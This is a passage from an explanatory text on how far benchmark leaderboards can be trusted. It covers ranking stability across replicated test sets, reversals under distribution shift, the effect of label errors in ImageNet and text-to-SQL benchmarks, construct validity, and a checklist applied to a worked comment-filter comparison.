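Models ranked almost the same on the replicated ImageNet test set as on the original. Recht and colleagues list the ranks of eight of their models, and four have the same rank on both sets. Two in the middle dropped one place. PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first, but they scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the original set, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. These scores are too close for either test set to rank the two models reliably.

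*Accuracy on the Line* tested how far this pattern extends by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotting each model's accuracy on a standard test set against its accuracy on a diagnostic one, both on the probit scale. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the diagnostic scores that a straight line accounts for.

| Standard test set | Diagnostic set | Models | $R^2$ |
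|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a replication | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes but pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, animal photographs | Other cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, animal photographs | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |
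| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise | – | 0.44 |

Changing a network's size, its training time or the share of the training data used changed its accuracy on both the standard CIFAR-10 test set and CIFAR-10.2, but the two scores stayed on the same linear trend.

Models with similar scores can change order on the new test set even when $R^2$ is near 1. If the new scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the probit scale, an $R^2$ of 0.996 still leaves a standard deviation of about $0.3\sqrt{0.004} = 0.019$ around the fitted line. For a model with 75% accuracy, that is 0.6 percentage points, enough to swap two models half a point apart.

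*Accuracy on the Line* also offers a simple explanation for the line. Take two classes whose inputs cluster around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, with random noise of size $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $A = \Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$. In the new data, the clusters move to $\pm(\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the noise becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

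$$\Phi^{-1}(A') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights fixed beforehand, so the last term is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. All classifiers then lie close to one line, as in the difficulty model. The last term matters if the data change in a direction that some classifiers rely on more than others, as happens with a shortcut. The argument also assumes that the noise keeps its shape. Replacing the random noise on the CIFAR-10 pictures with noise that varied in the same pattern as the pictures raised $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.93.

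The order of models can carry over to other tasks too, though less reliably. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which 16 models ranked almost the same on ImageNet as on tasks such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are also collections of web pictures. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) looked at datasets not scraped from the web. On four of them (camera-trap photographs, retina scans, diseased cassava leaves and microscope images of proteins), a model's average accuracy on the other real-world datasets predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

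### Where the order breaks or reverses

Camelyon17 is a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* found no linear relationship between models' accuracy on its standard test set and their accuracy at an unseen hospital. Among models that scored 95% on the standard test set, accuracy at the unseen hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

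*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports a worse result on the same data. The team took ten copies of a network, pretrained with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every copy, the versions with higher standard accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The differences in standard accuracy were small, so the team also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each to rely on different features, which gave a wider range of scores. In these groups, as standard accuracy rose, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

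Pooling the results hid this pattern. When Teney and colleagues put all ten copies in one plot and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the falling trend disappeared, leaving a vertical streak of models with similar standard scores and very different new ones. They argue that earlier studies missed reversals for this reason. They also cite work on datasets with distinct subgroups, where some models improve on one subgroup as they get worse on another, while the average over all subgroups can still rise.

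The team found reversals of varying strength on four of five further datasets. On two of them, the training method with the best standard score was not the best on the new data, so the problem extends beyond choosing when to stop training. But these experiments compare variants of a few networks, some of them trained to be unusual. They show that a standard score can be a bad way to choose between versions of a model, and are weaker evidence about how independently developed models rank on a public leaderboard.

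Wrong training labels can also reverse the ranking of classifiers, if shortcuts are present. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. They corrupted each training label with a probability of 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 networks. Among networks that had memorised every training label, those with higher standard accuracy did worse on images without the regional pattern. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and weakly positive when they were noisy but not all memorised.

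To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use features that have nothing to do with the class. These features do little harm while the data stay the same, but they can mislead the network when the data change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses $k$ irrelevant features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and the new data shift those features against the weights by an average of $\gamma$, with a spread of $\sigma$. If $C$ is the highest score that the classifier gives any example of the positive class, a correctly classified positive example becomes an error with a probability of at least

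$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right),$$

provided that $C \le k\tau\gamma$. With $\tau=0.1$, $M=0.2$, $\gamma=\sigma=0.5$ and $C=2$, the guaranteed error is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. In their simulations, more training data raised standard accuracy but lowered accuracy on the shifted data when labels were noisy. The noise in the satellite experiment was far heavier than the error rates of most published datasets, so a reversal this clear is probably uncommon in practice.

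These results suggest that models usually keep their leaderboard order on a new test set if its examples come from a similar source or are merely harder, the models learned from similar data, and their scores differ by more than the scatter around the line. The order is unreliable if the new data change a feature that the models use as a shortcut, or if the models differ mainly in how closely they fitted the training set.

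Models with different training data can also lie on different lines. *Accuracy on the Line* found that networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lost less accuracy on the replication than networks trained on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard order is therefore less reliable for the company if its rival trained on different comments. The company's fall from 94.0% to 76.0% is a shift of −0.85 on the probit scale. If both filters were on the same line, the same shift would lower the rival's accuracy from 92.0% to about 71%.

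### What label errors do to the order

Label errors in the test set need not change the order at all. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with which examples a classifier finds difficult. A classifier with true accuracy $A^*$ reproduces a wrong label only when it makes a mistake itself, so its measured accuracy is

$$A = (1-e)A^* + e(1-A^*) = (1-2e)A^* + e.$$

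The expected score rises with $A^*$ as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the better classifier is still expected to score higher. The label errors shrink its lead, though. With 6% of labels wrong, a true lead of 1 point appears as 0.88 points and takes more test examples to detect.

The order can change if one classifier reproduces more of the errors than another. Using the correction $A^* = A - r + c$ from the audit of label errors, the true lead of classifier 1 over classifier 2 is

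$$A_1^* - A_2^* = (A_1 - A_2) - (r_1 - c_1) + (r_2 - c_2).$$

Neither $r$ nor $c$ can exceed the error rate $e$, so the correction can change the lead by at most $2e$. A lead larger than $2e$ therefore holds under any pattern of label errors, but whether a smaller lead holds depends on which classifiers share the annotators' mistakes.

Under the new ImageNet labels by Volkov and colleagues, the first two and last three of ten models keep their places. The five in between, which were only 2.2 points apart from top to bottom on the original labels, change order. EfficientNetV2 and DINOv3, which both use ImageNet's training labels, fall from third to fifth and from fifth to seventh. The other three, trained on images with captions, all rise. Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, 41 keep their order. In the earlier study by Kisel and colleagues, with 13 models, the models in third to seventh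 place also change order, and again none moves more than two places.

The corrections also make the top scores on the original leaderboard less informative. Of the 48,114 images that contain any ImageNet class, 4,150 have an original label that the new annotators did not confirm. A classifier that gave only correct answers could therefore score at most 91.4% on the original labels, and only if it picked the recorded class for every image with several correct ones. EVA-02 already scores 91.3%, partly by reproducing wrong labels, so a model that beats it may just be reproducing more of them.

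*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which introduced the corrected ReaL labels, found a strong linear relationship between accuracy on the original labels and accuracy on the corrected ones among the weaker half of its models. The relationship weakened among the best models, some of which already agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did.

The ranking of models on a hard test set can be stable even when many labels are wrong. Guo compared rankings by original and strictly corrected scores on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. $\tau$ was 0.93, so about 96% of pairs of models kept their order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Some conclusions drawn from the ranking were less stable. Guo also compared 22 models trained on captioned images with the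 line on which other models fall. The group was 3.7 points below the line with ImageNet-Hard's original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected ones. Language models supplied some of those corrections. On the half with human corrections, the group stayed below the line, by 12.5 points before correction and 8.4 after.

The worst published case involves systems that translate English questions into SQL database queries. This is not classification, but a benchmark still compares each system's output with an answer recorded by annotators. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had experts check examples from two popular benchmarks and found errors in 263 of 498 from BIRD and 76 of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question asked about grades 1 through 12, but the recorded query also counted kindergarten.

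The team then corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD examples and reran the 16 open-source leaderboard systems it could reproduce. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh, and another system dropped from second to eleventh. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, where 1 means identical orders.

Shared mistakes explain part of this. In five examples, the annotators forgot to exclude duplicates when counting. CHESS excluded them, so the benchmark marked its answers wrong. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, made the annotators' mistake in two examples and lost credit for both after the annotations were corrected.

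The team also rewrote 19 of the questions and 17 of the background notes that systems receive, so the systems faced a partly different test. CHESS apparently lost a net three points on examples whose annotations had not changed, so some of the movement may come from rerunning the systems. With 16 systems, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Still, the ranking on the 100 original examples correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full benchmark, so the small sample alone does not explain the reshuffle. When errors affect about half the examples and the systems score close together, the published order is weak evidence of which is best.

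### Whether the score measures what its name promises

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or the ability to recognise objects. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct that people use it to measure. A test can have low construct validity even if every label is correct and the models rank in the same order on every replication, because a replication repeats the choices made in designing the original.

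Statistics alone cannot settle what a leaderboard score is worth. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* applies validity theory, from psychological testing, to ImageNet. It examines whether the pictures cover the full meaning of each class and whether the scoring rule captures success at image classification. ImageNet's makers aimed for variety in size, pose and lighting, but they also added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder. Because the classes are equally large, about 9% of the score depends on telling dogs apart. That suits a test of fine distinctions better than a test of everyday object recognition. The study also argues that the scoring rule is hard to justify, since many images have more than one right answer.

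Testing object recognition more directly can change which model scores highest. Volkov and colleagues cropped 38,628 regions from ImageNet pictures, each with exactly one annotated object and as much of its surroundings as possible. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on these crops, while SigLIP2-g, a model trained on captions, fell from 89.0% to 78.9% and overtook it. EVA-02's lead on whole images therefore seems to depend partly on the rest of the scene. The crops are not a neutral test either, because EVA-02 trained on whole photographs and the selection leaves out objects that overlap others.

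Tsipras and colleagues found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy make more human-like errors, and that on average annotators could not tell the best models' predictions from the official labels. They also found that models get some of their accuracy from features of ImageNet that people don't notice. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can name things in photographs like ImageNet's, and weaker evidence that it recognises objects in general.

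In encrypted traffic classification, for example, the gap between what a benchmark is named for and what it tests is large. The task is to identify which application or website a network connection belongs to from the timing and size of its encrypted messages. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, audited 13 public datasets for this task and found two recurring problems.

Some datasets give every connection the label of the session in which it was recorded, so background traffic from Windows is labeled Skype if somebody was using Skype at the time. In one such dataset, ISCXVPN, 70% of the connections had exactly the same input features as connections with a different label, so no classifier using those features can exceed a balanced accuracy of 84.4%.

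Other datasets keep only connections that carry the visited website's own name. Loading a page also opens connections to many other servers, so this discards most of the traffic. Huang and Yang used software in the browser to record which visit caused each connection, and found that only 13.6% of the connections passed the name filter. When they trained three published methods on the filtered connections and tested them on all connections, balanced accuracy was 13 to 43 points lower than on the filtered ones. Some of that loss comes from training on so narrow a sample, and methods trained on all connections might do better. But the filtered scores greatly overstated how well the trained methods could recognise website visits.

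Huang and Yang propose that a benchmark should have correct labels, examples that represent the whole stated task, and enough published evidence for outsiders to check both. The comment filter's standard test set does not cover the whole task, because its annotators counted only attacks on individual people as abuse. The filter's 94.0% score therefore measures how often it agrees with the original annotators about personal attacks, in comments like the ones they collected.

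### Questions to ask of a reported score

Most of these checks cost little compared with building a classifier, and a careful benchmark report answers several of them.

1. What share of the labels is wrong, according to people who labelled a random sample without seeing the recorded answers? Twice this share is the most that corrections can change a lead.
2. Where are the class definitions and the annotators' instructions? Without them, nobody can distinguish a label error from a difference in rules, or say what the score measures.
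3. How many test examples have copies or near copies in the training data, including the data of any pretrained model? The score on the remaining examples should appear next to the full one.
4. How do the same models score on a second set from another source? Several models are better than one, because their scores show whether the order holds and whether some models lie on a different line.
5. How wide are the intervals? If exactly one of two models is right on a share $d$ of $n$ examples, a lead smaller than about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$ could be chance. For models that somebody trained, the variation between training runs comes on top.
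6. Is the lead over the next model larger than all of these uncertainties? If not, the two are tied, whatever their positions on the list.

Suppose the company applies these checks to its rival, which trained on comments from another website. On the standard set, one filter is right and the other wrong on 6% of the comments. The margin of error on the 2.0-point lead is therefore about 0.7 points, so chance does not explain the lead.

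But 3% of the standard labels are wrong, and correcting them could change the company's lead by up to 6 points. The company's filter reproduces two-thirds of the wrong labels and the rival only a third, so correcting them raises the rival's score from 92.0% to 93.0% and eliminates the lead. Removing the test comments that also appear in the company's training data then puts the rival ahead, because its own training data contain none of them and its score stays at about 93.0%. On the new comments, the rival scores 82.0%.

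| Test | Company's filter | Rival | Company's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set, recorded labels | 94.0 | 92.0 | +2.0 |
| Standard set, corrected labels | 93.0 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard set, corrected labels, no copied comments | 91.5 | 93.0 | −1.5 |
| New comments, recorded labels | 76.0 | 82.0 | −6.0 |

If exactly one of the two filters is right on 20% of the new comments, the difference between their scores on those comments has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, which is small enough to conclude that the rival is better on them. The rival also scored 11 points above the 71% it would have scored if it were on the same line as the company's filter. If the rival had been an older version of that filter, trained on the same comments, 71% would have been the expected score, and the leaderboard would probably have ranked the two correctly.
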